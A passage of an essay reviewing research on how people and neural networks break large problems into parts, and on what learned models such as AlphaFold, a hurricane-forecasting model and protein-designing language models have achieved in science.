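If people set subgoals to save computation, they should choose the ones that save the most. Correa, Ho and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost*, using trips around small networks of places. Their model scores each possible subgoal, and the score falls as the resulting trips take more steps or more time to plan. A familiar café can score well as a subgoal on a trip from work to the post office, even if the route through it isn't the quickest, because that route takes less planning.

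There are 11,117 ways to connect eight places so that every place is reachable from every other. The researchers randomly picked 30 of these networks from those with enough long trips. Each participant learned one network by making 60 trips around it, seeing only the connections from the current place while travelling. The researchers then asked about subgoals in ten trips. Of the 952 people who finished, the researchers included the 806 who had navigated well enough.

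The researchers tried their model with three methods of planning. The first checks all routes up to one step long, then all routes up to two steps, and so on. The second spreads outwards from the start and remembers every place it has reached. The third moves at random. The researchers also tested two rival theories and three simple rules. The table shows how much better each one predicted people's answers than random guessing did. Higher numbers are better.

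| Prediction | "What location would you set as a subgoal?" | "Choose a location you would visit along the way" |
|---|---|---|
| Rule: places on many shortest routes | 5,598 | 4,666 |
| Planning cost, checking ever longer routes | 5,183 | 3,941 |
| Planning cost, spreading outwards | 4,413 | 3,403 |
| Solway and colleagues (2014): regions that make the best routes shortest to describe | 3,930 | 3,073 |
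| Tomov and colleagues (2020): groups with many connections inside and few between | 3,679 | 3,056 |
| Rule: places with many connections | 2,534 | 1,923 |
| Rule: split the network in two | 1,504 | 1,236 |
| Planning cost, wandering at random | 687 | 1,822 |

The theory of Tomov and colleagues is close to the idea that problems come in parts, since it is based on finding nearly separate groups of places. It predicted people's subgoals less well than did the amount of computation needed to plan with either of the two systematic methods. People also favoured certain places as subgoals in some networks that had no obvious groups, which counts against the view that people only follow divisions that are already there.

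But the best predictor was a simple rule based on the network, with no assumptions about the planner's mind. Correa and colleagues suggest that people use something like this rule as a shortcut for estimating how much computation planning will take, since the rule and the amount of computation lead to similar predictions. They admit that people probably don't apply the rule itself, which takes a lot of calculation because it requires the shortest routes between all pairs of places.

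People's answers about subgoals also matched their behaviour only loosely. When several routes were equally short, 75.3% of the routes people took passed through the subgoal they later named, compared with the 70.5% expected if they had chosen among those routes at random. The instructions also told them that setting subgoals might help, so the experiment is better evidence about where people divide a trip than about whether they would divide it unprompted.

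### Seven obstacles in a maze

People can also make a problem smaller by leaving things out. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021) proposed in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan* that before planning, people form a simplified picture of the task that balances usefulness against complexity. In their model, a picture's value is how well the resulting plan works in the real task, minus the number of things in the picture. In a maze where each step loses one point, including an obstacle in the picture is worthwhile if it saves more than one step.

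In the first experiment, 161 people moved a dot through 12 mazes with seven obstacles each, then rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. They reported more awareness of the obstacles that were worth including according to the model. Another experiment used mazes in which some obstacles were far from the best route but still mattered for choosing it. After each maze, the 78 participants saw two obstacles and had to pick the one that had been in the maze. The model predicted which obstacles they remembered.

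People might remember an obstacle just because they saw it or passed it, so the researchers ran two controls. In one, 88 people looked at the same mazes for as long as the planners had, but did a task that involved no planning. In the other, 80 people followed a trail along an earlier participant's route. The control groups' memories did not fully account for what the planners remembered.

The researchers compared their model with ten other predictors, including an obstacle's distance from the route and how often various search methods would run into it. For each of nine measures of attention and memory, removing the model's prediction caused the largest or second-largest loss of fit.

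The experiments show that people behave as if each extra obstacle they consider carried a penalty, but not where the penalty comes from. It could reflect a small working memory, or the time and effort of looking. Without a penalty, nothing in the model would favor leaving any obstacles out. The mazes were also very simple, though *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) has since applied the approach to driving.

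### The same evidence in a different order

*Constructing Deep Concepts through Shallow Search* (Zhao, Lucas and Bramley, 2024) describes an experiment that gives more direct evidence of limited capacity. People watched six animated examples and tried to work out a rule. The rule was that one object's new value equaled its old value multiplied by the number of stripes on a second object, minus the number of spots on that second object.

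One group first saw three examples that required only the multiplication, and then three that introduced the spots. Most of these people worked out the multiplication and then found the whole rule. Another group saw the same two sets in the opposite order and tended to give complicated rules or say they didn't know.

Both groups had seen the same evidence by the end. A reasoner who could compare every possible rule with all six examples at once would reach the same answer whatever order the examples came in. The difference between the groups therefore suggests that people search only a few rules at a time and build on what they have already found. Zhao and colleagues fitted a model that does this by storing simple rules and combining them into complicated ones. The model also explains some failures, in which people start with a misleading idea and have trouble dropping it.

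### Why mathematicians name things

Mathematicians also store results under short names, such as "group". Ruelle points out that structures like groups are generally not visible in the axioms, the basic assumptions from which mathematicians derive everything else. In principle, a machine could list consequences of the axioms without naming a group. Ruelle attributes the names partly to small working memory, and partly to the brain's slowness and its use of natural language, which also favour short expressions. He concludes that the theorems and structures people can understand are "a rather limited view of the whole of mathematics".

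The opposing view is that these structures belong to mathematics itself. For example, if you repeat any operation in a finite group as many times as the group has operations, you end up where you started. The same short proof covers the eight symmetries of a square and the Rubik's cube's roughly 43 billion billion operations. A machine without the concept of a group would have to prove the result separately for each case, or find the general proof under another name. The concept saves work for any finite reasoner, however large its working memory.

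Ruelle says that features of the brain explain the use of structures "at least in part", together with logical necessity. Human limits could still affect which of the many possible structures mathematicians study. One test would be to have a machine develop mathematics without learning from human texts and see whether it arrived at groups.

*Getting the Picture* (Akerlof, Holden and Li, 2026) presents a theory of everyday reasoning in which people can combine only a few facts at once, so they work in steps. One example is an investor who can save $5,000 in tax by selling an asset next year instead of this year. Five simple facts are enough to show this, but hardly anyone can see it just by reading them. The paper adds that even someone with ample capacity would struggle without concepts such as "the total tax across both years".

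### The price of reusing parts

Frankland, Webb and Cohen argue in *No Coincidence, George* that people's capacity is limited because they reuse the same ideas for different things, which is also a strength. Someone who has separate ideas of "green" and "triangle" can understand a green triangle without having seen one. But a person looking at a green square and a red circle uses the same ideas of colour and shape for both objects, and may mistakenly remember a green circle. The more objects there are, the more they interfere with one another. In a simulated memory built on this principle, accuracy dropped sharply between three and four items, much as it does in people.

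*Bound by semanticity* (Nurisso, Fernando and colleagues, 2025) derives a version of this trade-off mathematically. Its simplest model takes in two items, such as two colours, and then picks the one closer to a test colour. The model treats colours within a certain distance of each other as similar and can't compare colours further apart. Let b be the share of all colours that count as similar to a given one. If the colours are evenly spread, the probability of a correct answer is 1/2 + b − b² for a new test colour, and 1 − b/2 if the test colour is one of the original two.

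With b at 10%, the model recognises a colour it has seen 95% of the time but judges new colours correctly only 59% of the time, little better than guessing. Raising b to 50% increases accuracy on new colours to 75% but lowers recognition to 75%. With more items to keep apart, recognition falls further, to 47% for four items and 25% for eight.

On this account, the limit comes from reusing the same representations in different combinations, so extra memory would not necessarily remove it. Giving every combination of colour and shape a separate representation would prevent the mix-ups, but *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models* (2024) points out that it would also make new combinations harder to handle.

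Another solution is to take the objects one at a time. Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, studied models that answer questions about images. When one of these models searched for a green T, it attended mainly to objects that shared a feature with it, such as a green L or a red T. Training models to point to each object in turn eliminated the mix-ups and helped with unfamiliar scenes. The models did better when they divided the task, even though they have no human working memory.

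A different proposal is that a small memory helps a learner by forcing it to find reusable parts. In *Human-like Fleeting Memory Improves Language Learning but Impairs Reading Time Prediction*, Thamma and Heilbron (2025) tested whether forgetting helps small language models. They trained the models on either 10 million words, about what a child hears in the first two to five years, or 100 million. Some of the models gradually lost access to earlier words.

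The models did worse when they began forgetting words immediately, but slightly better when they kept the last few words perfectly and forgot only earlier ones. This delayed forgetting raised their accuracy at choosing the grammatical sentence from a pair by 1.0 percentage point with the smaller training set and 2.3 with the larger. It may have helped the models learn abstract patterns, or it may just have made them rely more on nearby words, which usually matter most in a sentence. The researchers expect the benefit to shrink with billions of words, because a model can then learn from the data which words matter.

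Varied training data, as well as a small capacity, can also make a learner reuse parts. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) tested networks on new combinations of familiar features. Training on a wider variety of combinations helped, but more examples of the same combinations were not enough. Removing a memory limit might therefore harm a learner when data are scarce, but much less when data are plentiful and varied.

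### Would a larger mind stop dividing?

None of these experiments tested whether increasing a person's capacity makes them divide problems less. The evidence is therefore indirect, but the effort of thinking likely affects which subgoals people choose, what they leave out, and which ideas they build on. A reasoner with greater capacity could probably take larger steps and leave out less.

A mind without human limits would probably still divide large problems. Subgoals save any finite planner a lot of work, general concepts save it from proving the same thing repeatedly, and taking objects one at a time prevents mix-ups that come from reusing parts. Brodie's causal claim is therefore partly right about how people divide problems, but it doesn't follow that division is useful only to minds with those limits.

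There is much less evidence that science as a whole is divided into fields because people's capacity is limited. The experiments tested one person at a time, on networks of eight places and mazes with seven obstacles. A university may have separate departments of chemistry and economics because nobody can master both, because molecules and prices mostly don't affect each other, or because chemists need to talk to other chemists. Experiments on individual planning can't distinguish between these explanations.

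## How can a neural network learn from thousands of variables?

People divide large problems into parts because they can keep only a few things in mind at once, but a computer running a neural network can easily store a million numbers. The number of possible cases still grows exponentially with the number of variables. Yet neural networks learn from photographs with a million variables, and mathematicians and physicists have worked out some of the reasons.

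### Fitting a network to examples

A neural network consists of many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and passes the total to the next layer. In many networks, a unit passes on zero instead of a negative total. The weights and constants are the network's parameters. A shallow network has one layer of units between its inputs and its output, while a deep network has several.

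Training starts from random weights. A program runs an example through the network, measures how wrong the output is, and calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the error. It then moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. This method is called gradient descent.

Suppose a network has one weight, 3, and the correct output for an input of 2 is 10. The network's output is 3 × 2 = 6, so the squared error is 16. The slope of the squared error is 2 × (6 − 10) × 2 = −16, so increasing the weight reduces the error. If the program increases the weight by 0.05 times the size of the slope, the weight becomes 3.8, the output 7.6 and the squared error 5.76. After another step, the squared error is about 2.1. Large networks learn the same way, with billions of weights and many examples.

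*Position* (Danhofer, D'Ascenzo et al., 2025) explains that the aim is a low average error on all the data the network might be given. Nobody can measure that error, so the program reduces the error on the training examples instead, which a network could achieve by memorising them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a way to judge this risk by labelling the examples with coin flips. If some setting of the parameters matches the coin flips closely, a close match with the real labels is weak evidence that the network has found a pattern. If no setting does, a close match with the real labels will probably carry over to new examples.

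### The curse of dimensionality

When there are many variables, a network can rarely predict a new case from similar training examples, because hardly any examples are similar. Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023) point out in *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* that if P examples are spread over d dimensions, the distance between neighbours shrinks only as P^(−1/d). Halving that distance takes twice as many examples in one dimension, but 2^50 times as many, or about a million billion, in 50 dimensions.

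The number of parameters can grow just as fast. *Why and When Can Deep* (Poggio, Mhaskar and colleagues, 2016) reviews a theorem showing that approximating a general function of d variables to within an error e takes on the order of (1/e)^(d/s) parameters. Here s is the number of derivatives whose size is bounded, so a larger s means a smoother function. If s is 1, only the slope is bounded.

With eight variables, s = 1 and an error of 0.1, the formula gives 10^8, or 100 million parameters, and each further variable multiplies the number by ten. This exponential growth is called the curse of dimensionality. No reasonable method can avoid it if the function is known only to be smooth. Extreme smoothness would help, but a function of 50 variables would need 25 bounded derivatives to bring the number of parameters down to 100.

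Similarly, Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick (2016) point out in *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?* that describing a typical yes/no rule over n variables takes at least 2^n bits. When n exceeds 260, that is more bits than there are atoms in the universe, so no network anyone could build can represent most such rules. Since networks are useful anyway, the rules people want them to learn must be a tiny and unusual minority.

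### Fewer dimensions than pixels

Photographs of a clock may have a million pixels each, but if only the minute hand moves, one number determines the picture. The photographs then lie along a curve in a space of a million dimensions. The data's intrinsic dimension is the number of variables needed to locate an item on such a curve or surface. For ImageNet, a collection of about ten million photographs, one estimate is about 50.

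That is a huge reduction, but it is not enough to explain why learning works. Ignoring constants, ten million examples spread over 50 dimensions would still leave neighbours separated by about 72% of the width of the space. Cagnetta and colleagues add that older methods can also benefit from a low intrinsic dimension, so this benefit does not explain why deep networks do much better than those methods on many kinds of data.

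The network also has to work out the few important variables from the pixels. Danhofer and colleagues say it is an open question whether this can be learned efficiently for complicated data while preserving which items are close to each other.

### Locality and symmetry

Lin and colleagues argue that the laws of physics also make learning easier. Suppose a microphone measures air pressure 1,000 times, and we want a formula for how likely each possible recording is. In general, specifying the formula could take infinitely many numbers. If its logarithm involves at most interactions between pairs of measurements, about half a million are enough. If only neighbouring measurements interact, the number falls to about 2,000. If the same rules also apply at every moment of the recording, it falls to three.

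The restriction to neighbours is called locality, and the restriction to one formula everywhere is a symmetry. Lin and colleagues note that both are common in physics, and that its basic equations usually multiply no more than four quantities together. Box and Hunter made a similar assumption when they left complicated interactions out of their experiments.

Engineers often build locality and symmetry into networks that process images. In a convolutional network, each unit takes its input from a small patch, and units in the same layer use the same weights for every patch. Poggio and colleagues tested which of these matters more by training networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Networks with small patches did much better than networks whose units took in the whole image, even when each patch had its own weights. Locality therefore seems to have mattered more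 than shared weights.

Physics cannot be the whole explanation, though. Lin and colleagues accept that data from a simple process can look very complicated if some variables are missing or the instruments record a complicated mixture of them. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) objects that the simplicity of physical equations does not explain how networks find the functions that recognise a dog from pixels, which is what really needs explaining.

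### Functions made of smaller functions

A knockout tournament finds the best of eight players through seven matches between two players each. The result depends on all eight players, but it is a compositional function, meaning it is built from simpler functions that each take only a few variables.

Poggio and colleagues considered functions with the same structure. Four functions combine eight variables in pairs, two more combine the four results, and a final one combines the last two. With s = 1 and an error of 0.1, each function of two variables takes about 10^2 = 100 parameters, so all seven take about 700, compared with 100 million for a general function of eight variables.

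| Variables | General function | Tree of two-variable functions |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 10^8 | 700 |
| 64 | 10^64 | 6,300 |
| 1,024 | 10^1,024 | 102,300 |

These figures ignore constant factors, so only the difference in growth is reliable. To benefit, a network needs several layers, and its connections must include those of the tree, though extra connections don't harm the result. The network can also need less data. In *New Approximation Results and Optimal Estimation for Fully Connected Deep Neural Networks* (2025), the rate at which the error falls with more examples depends on the part with the most inputs, not on the total number of variables.

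Danhofer and colleagues proved that every function a computer can calculate efficiently is compositional, because a circuit of small components, each with only a few inputs, can calculate it. So a deep network of manageable size can approximate any such function well, but gradient descent won't necessarily find that network.

### Finding hidden symbols

To study whether training can find the parts, Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues invented the random hierarchy model, a family of artificial problems that resemble a simple language. In its simplest form, there are m ways to write each class as a pair of symbols, m ways to write each of those symbols as a pair of lower-level symbols, and so on for L levels. These rules are random, and pairs that stand for the same higher-level symbol are synonyms. The network receives only the bottom row of symbols and has to work out the class.

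One version has eight classes, three levels, eight possible symbols at each level, and eight ways to write each symbol. The bottom row contains eight symbols, so there are 8^8, or 16,777,216, possible rows. The researchers found that deep networks need a number of examples roughly equal to the number of classes times m^L, where m is the number of ways to write each symbol and L is the number of levels. Here that is 8 × 8^3, or 4,096. Shallow networks, which they tested on smaller problems, needed a substantial share of all possible rows.

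A low intrinsic dimension cannot explain this result, because the rows fill the whole space. Smoothness cannot explain it either, because changing one symbol can change the class.

Deep networks succeed because pairs of symbols that are synonyms occur as often as each other within any class, while pairs with different meanings usually do not. With enough examples, a network can use this to group the synonyms together. If there are v symbols and C classes, the real differences in frequency between pairs have a relative size of about √(mv/m^L), and the random error in measuring them from P examples is about √(Cmv/P). These are equal when P = C × m^L, which is the number of examples the networks needed. Once a network had trained on enough examples, swapping synonyms in the input made little difference to its second layer.

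They then changed the rules so that every pair was equally common in every class, which meant that no part gave a clue to the answer on its own. The problem still consisted of the same kind of small parts, but the deep networks did little better than guessing, even after training on more than 90% of all possible rows.

### From artificial languages to real text

In *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining*, Ren, Dandi and colleagues (2026) supported these results with a proof that a deep network trained one layer at a time can learn such problems from about m^L examples, under mild conditions. More generally, they expect this kind of training to work if the answer is correlated with the low-level parts, if the lower layers can learn from that correlation without fitting the wrong things, and if what they learn is useful to later layers. Their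 network learned substitutes that worked well enough, so it did not have to recover the actual rules, which is generally impossible from the rows and classes alone.

The number of examples also depends on what the network has to predict. Each unknown rule between the symbols it uses and the symbol it predicts multiplies that number by about m. Learning the hidden levels by predicting missing symbols in the bottom row takes about v × m^(L+1) examples. Korchinski, Favero and Wyart (2026) showed in *Learn from your own latents and not from tokens* that a network can instead predict the higher-level symbols it has already worked out. This takes roughly v × m^3 examples, however many levels there are. With ten symbols (v), ten ways to write each one (m) and six levels (L), the number of examples falls from 100 million to 10,000.

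In real languages, some expressions are much more common than others. In *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features*, Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart (2025) gave the rules unequal frequencies. This changed how quickly networks learned to classify, but not the overall rate at which they improved at predicting the next symbol.

*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) tested a related theory on actual text. It measured how quickly the correlation between words fades with distance, and how much easier the next word is to predict from a longer passage. These two measurements were enough to predict how fast small language models would improve with more text. For a collection of short children's stories, the part of the error that more data could remove was proportional to P^(−0.185),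 where P is the amount of text, so ten times as much text reduces it by about 35%. For Wikipedia articles, it was proportional to P^(−0.141), so the same increase reduces it by about 28%.

In this theory, models improve mainly by learning to use words from further back. For the stories, using words twice as far back requires about 3.4 times as much text. If a model had to learn separately what follows every possible passage, doubling the passage length would require vastly more text. The tests covered only passages of a few tens of words, so they do not show whether the theory holds for the largest language models.

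### Structure that nobody has named

To avoid exponential growth, even a large network without human concepts needs a problem with the right structure, such as local interactions or small parts that give some clue to the answer. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) concludes that locality and compositionality are the two key principles of deep learning. Both also help people divide problems. Simon suggested that people may fail to notice important systems that lack nearly separate parts, and networks might have trouble with many of the same systems.

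But Brodie is right that networks may find things people would miss. In the random hierarchy model, nobody tells the network which pairs are synonyms, and it doesn't need names for the groups it forms. It can find the synonyms by combining many weak correlations, which would take a person an enormous amount of counting. A learned model could therefore divide a scientific problem in a way that no scientist has thought of, or use parts with too many variables for a person to consider together.

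People still provide some of the structure, so even a network without human concepts can depend on a person's idea of what the problem is like. Engineers designed convolutional networks to process images in small patches because nearby pixels tend to belong together. Ren and colleagues designed their network around the number of symbols in each group.

### When the slopes give no direction

Gradient descent can fail badly on parity, the rule for the hall light, even though parity is easy to build from small parts. Someone can work out whether each pair of switches has an odd or even number up, then combine the results in pairs. But none of these smaller results gives any clue to the answer on its own.

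*Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (2017) describes an experiment in which a network had to learn the parity of a randomly chosen subset of d bits. The network was large enough to represent the parity of any subset, but when d was about 30, it did no better than guessing after a reasonable amount of training.

In *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, Shoshani and Shamir (2025) proved that learning can be hard even when the subset is always the same, so the difficulty is not just that 30 bits have about a billion subsets to choose from. They studied networks with one hidden layer. If k bits matter, k + 1 units are enough to represent the rule. But for almost all random starting weights, the slopes are exponentially small, because examples that push a weight up almost exactly cancel those that push it down. The weights then change almost at random, and the number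 of steps needed to make real progress grows exponentially with k.

This proof applies to a standard kind of shallow network trained by gradient descent with random noise added at each step, so it does not show that parity is hard for every method. Each example gives an equation about which switches are connected, in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. Solving the equations takes a number of random examples roughly proportional to the number of switches, and a person could do it for forty switches with pencil and paper. Someone who thinks of this method can easily beat a network trained the usual way.

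The proof does not rule out every network either. Shoshani and Shamir mention specially designed networks that can learn any parity because their training carries out the same algebra. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) points out that an algorithm can reconstruct a parity rule from the slopes on a list of random examples.

Ordinary networks can learn parity if only a few bits matter. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, 2022) found that several kinds of network learned the parity of k bits out of n after about n^O(k) steps, which means n raised to a power that grows in proportion to k. The search grows quickly as k increases. For example, forty bits contain 9,880 groups of three but about 138 billion groups of twenty. The networks often succeeded suddenly after a long period without visible improvement, although their weights had been changing in useful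 ways.

Showing the network intermediate results can make the problem much easier. In an example from *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025), revealing one bit turns a parity of three bits into a parity of two.

### No free lunch

According to the no-free-lunch theorems, if all possible rules are equally likely, no learner does better than any other on cases outside its training data. In the tennis example, a neural network, a scientist and a coin flip would all be right half the time on average for the unseen kinds of day.

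Wolfram's *Can AI Solve Science?* illustrates the need for suitable assumptions with simple networks trained on part of a regular wave. The networks reproduced that part reasonably well but continued it wrongly, and changing the formula inside their units changed the shape of the continuation. Wolfram concludes that there is no "model-less model".

The theorems leave open the possibility that a machine could do better than people on every problem anyone cares about, because those problems are not a random selection from all possible rules. Almost all possible rules look like random noise. Lin and colleagues point out that neural networks and human brains would both fail to find useful patterns in them.

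### Easy to calculate but hard to learn

Some rules with a clear structure are also too hard to learn. Cryptography relies on one-way functions, which are easy to calculate but hard to reverse. For example, multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, but recovering them from the product is believed to be hard. Danhofer and colleagues explain that if one-way functions exist, there are rules that a computer can calculate quickly but that no fast method can learn from examples. This 1986 result by Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali holds however the learner represents the rule, so it would still apply to a different type of network or one that used no human concepts.

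But the result is about the hardest rules in a very large class. It does not show that the rules behind protein folding or the weather are among them, and fast methods can learn many simpler kinds of rule. Extra information can also help. Danhofer and colleagues argue that any efficiently computable function becomes learnable if there are training examples for each of its small parts, not just for the final answer.

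Some problems are hard even when the rules are known completely. One example is clearing as many lines as possible in Tetris when the player knows every piece that is coming. A method that always found the best play quickly could be adapted to quickly solve every problem whose solutions are easy to check, and most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists. According to OECS, an online encyclopedia of cognitive science, the proof uses sequences of pieces designed to be difficult, so it is weak evidence of how well a person or a program can play with the random sequences in a normal game.

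### When there is no shortcut

Wolfram argues that many systems are computationally irreducible, meaning there is no general way to predict what they will do with much less work than going through every step. His examples include cellular automata, rows of coloured cells in which a simple rule determines each new row from the one before.

Wolfram trained a network with about 800,000 parameters on 32 million examples of one automaton. The network received the first half of a pattern and had to predict the rest. It did well where the pattern was simple, but its predictions were only roughly right where the pattern was complicated. Small errors also led to larger ones further down the pattern.

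A different network might still find a shortcut. Wolfram noticed that this network sometimes improved suddenly during training, and he could not rule out further jumps. The general argument depends on his Principle of Computational Equivalence, which implies that people and machines cannot do computations more sophisticated than those of the systems they are trying to predict. The principle is a broad hypothesis about nature, and one network's failure is only weak evidence for it.

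If Wolfram is right, no learned model can always predict such systems in detail without doing about as much work as a step-by-step simulation. But a computer can run the simulation, often much faster than the real events happen. Irreducible systems can also have features that are easy to predict, like the averages in Weaver's example of millions of billiard balls. Wolfram calls these pockets of reducibility, and he expects learned models to help scientists find more of them.

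## What have learned models predicted that other methods could not?

Brodie writes in *A data science axiology* that learned models make discoveries "not otherwise possible", and gives protein folding as an example. But a model can improve on earlier methods without making a discovery of that kind. It might give more accurate or faster answers, or answer a question that no other method has answered, though another method could perhaps have done so with more time.

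Astronomers often find planets by looking for stars that dim at regular intervals as a planet passes in front. The planets Kepler-1705b and Kepler-1705c disturb each other's orbits, so the dimming they cause is irregular and easy to miss. Researchers discovered both planets using a neural network trained on many examples of such signals.

Vinuesa, Cinnella and colleagues describe this case in *Decoding complexity through machine learning is redefining scientific discovery*, which groups scientific problems by how much people already know about them. For example, physicists know the equations for turbulent fluids, but nobody has equations for how the brain works. A model needs more good data when people know less about the problem.

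### The shapes of proteins

The shape a protein folds into largely determines what it does. A protein of 300 amino acids has more than 2,000 atoms, not counting hydrogen, and each atom's position is given by three numbers. Finding a single structure by experiment could take months or years. Programs could predict structures, but they were often badly wrong unless somebody had already found the structure of a similar protein.

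In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 did much better than other methods at CASP, a contest in which teams predict protein structures that experimenters have found but not yet published. John Jumper and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, reported a median backbone error of 0.96 ångströms, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best method. For scale, a carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide.

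AlphaFold relied on a lot of human knowledge. It learned from decades of experiments, which had found the structures of about 100,000 different proteins. It also compares each protein with related proteins in other species. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often accompanies a mutation in the other, so pairs that change together are a clue to the shape. Biologists had already been using this clue for years. The designers also built some geometry into the network, such as the fact that no side of a triangle can be longer than the other two combined.

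By 2022, DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute had published AlphaFold's predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins. Experimenters working at their average pace over the previous six decades would have needed more than 100,000 years to determine that many. The institute rated about 35% of the predictions as highly accurate and another 45% as good enough for many purposes, based on AlphaFold's own confidence scores.

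AlphaFold was more accurate than other programs and much faster than experiments. For most of these proteins, an experiment could also have given an answer, and probably a better one. But nobody could have done experiments on all of them, so Brodie's claim is more convincing for the whole collection than for any single structure.

Predicted structures have also helped biologists find enzymes that older searches had missed. Biologists usually look for new enzymes by searching for similar amino acid sequences, but related proteins can keep similar shapes long after their sequences have become very different. According to the Innovative Genomics Institute, Jennifer Doudna and colleagues found previously unidentified Cas13 enzymes by combining AlphaFold's predicted structures with older computational tools.

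AlphaFold 3 followed in 2024. It also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs.

### Hurricanes

Conventional weather models divide the atmosphere into boxes and use the equations of physics to calculate how air, heat and moisture move between them. Forecasters needed two kinds for hurricanes. Global models with large boxes best predicted a storm's path, because huge air currents steer it. Local models with small boxes were better at predicting its strength, which depends on small-scale processes near its centre. Learned models were already improving rapidly at forecasting weather in general, but Fortune (2025) reported that experts did not yet consider them reliable enough to predict the strength of storms.

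Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext*, published in Nature in August 2026, presents a single learned model that predicts a storm's path, strength and wind pattern together. In tests on storms from 2023 and 2024, its three-day forecasts were on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. They were off by about 100 km in position and 11 knots (20 km/h) in wind speed. Google DeepMind says an improvement of this size would usually take about a decade.

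These models handle far more variables than a person could. GraphCast, an earlier DeepMind model, described the weather at a single moment with roughly 235 million numbers, 227 for each of about a million places.

The new model can also make a 15-day forecast in less than a minute on one of Google's chips. This lets forecasters run it 1,000 times for each storm, up from 50 in 2025, with slightly different results each time, and count how often the storm becomes dangerous. If the model correctly gives a disaster a 1% chance, there is about a 60% chance that none of 50 runs will show it, but at least one of 1,000 runs almost certainly will. The model's speed can therefore give forecasters a warning they would not otherwise have had.

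In 2025 the model helped the US National Hurricane Center predict that Hurricane Melissa would strengthen rapidly and hit Jamaica, so the center could warn people.

The model was trained on nearly 20 terabytes of atmospheric data and expert records of nearly 5,000 storms. Much of the atmospheric data comes from reanalysis, in which a physics-based model fills the gaps between past observations. The learned model therefore depends a good deal on the physics-based models it outperformed.

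But the model also seems to have found something people had missed. Scientists thought that predicting a storm's strength required very fine detail, but this model does so using squares 28 km across. Google DeepMind reports that a smaller version works well even with 111 km squares, and that nobody fully understands how the models get such accurate results from such coarse data.

### Designing new proteins

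Protein designers start with a function, such as binding to a particular target in the body, and look for a protein that performs it. A protein only 80 amino acids long has about 10^104 possible sequences. For years, designers mostly used Rosetta, a program that estimates how stable a structure would be, and very few of their designs worked. Joseph Watson and colleagues (2023) introduced RFdiffusion, a learned model of protein shapes. They reported that 19% of its designs bound to their targets, roughly 100 times the success rate of the Rosetta method on the same targets.

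In November 2026, OpenAI tested whether its general-purpose language models could design proteins that bind to chosen targets. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reports evidence of binding across five targets. The researchers gave GPT-6.2 the structure of each target and marked where the new protein should bind, and the model wrote code to design a suitable shape. Specialised models supplied the amino acids and helped choose which designs to test. The company Onava then made and tested the proteins.

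In other experiments, GPT-6.2 kept an existing protein's shape and chose new amino acids for all or part of it. The results in the table come from two news reports, 凤凰网's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026) and 羅's *GPT設計蛋白質 35個測出結合訊號* (2026).

| What GPT-6.2 designed | Tested | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| New shapes for five targets | 322 | 35 (11%) |
| New sequences for small proteins that bind MDM2 | 88 | 75 (85%) |
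| New sequences for small proteins that bind VEGF-A | 42 | 26 (62%) |
| New sequences for small proteins that bind PD-1 | 59 | 8 (14%) |
| New binding loops for six small antibodies | 182 | 128 (70%) |
| New versions of fragments of five medical antibodies | 272 | 179 (66%) |

Designing a new shape was much harder than changing the sequence of a protein that already worked. Of the 35 successes with new shapes, 18 were for the target IL-17A and only one was for the target TrkA.

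The 11% success rate is lower than the 19% for RFdiffusion, although the two experiments used partly different targets. 凤凰网 also reports that 43.7% of designs from OpenAI's newest internal model met the requirements on a computer benchmark, compared with 27.8% of RFdiffusion's. Nobody had yet tested those designs in a laboratory.

OpenAI's result is therefore impressive mainly because a general-purpose model could do so much of a specialist's job, not because it found proteins that other methods could not. Binding is also only the first step towards a useful drug. 羅 notes that researchers still have to find out whether the proteins are stable and safe, whether they bind to anything else, and whether they work as intended in the body.

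Anthropic's work on protein design in August 2026 is a clearer case of greater speed. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* reports that designing a protein for one target used to take months, while Anthropic gave its Claude models 48-hour sessions. The models had up to 12,500 hours on Nvidia H100 chips, equivalent to about 260 chips running for a full session. They also had plenty of human help. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests*, Anthropic supplied a protocol of about 16,000 words and existing design tools, including RFdiffusion.

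### A disputed enzyme discovery

In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had "autonomously discovered" a new enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. The system contains a reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. The enzyme's gene sits next to a partner gene and a long series of evenly spaced DNA repeats. The repeats resemble those in CRISPR, the bacterial system that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) says the company's scientists gave Claude "only high-level direction".

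Biologists normally search large gene databases with programs that sort genes by features chosen in advance, and experts then review the results. In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues point out that these programs miss unusual features that nobody thought to include, and that experts cannot read everything. They wanted to know whether language models could notice oddities the way an expert does, but in far more data.

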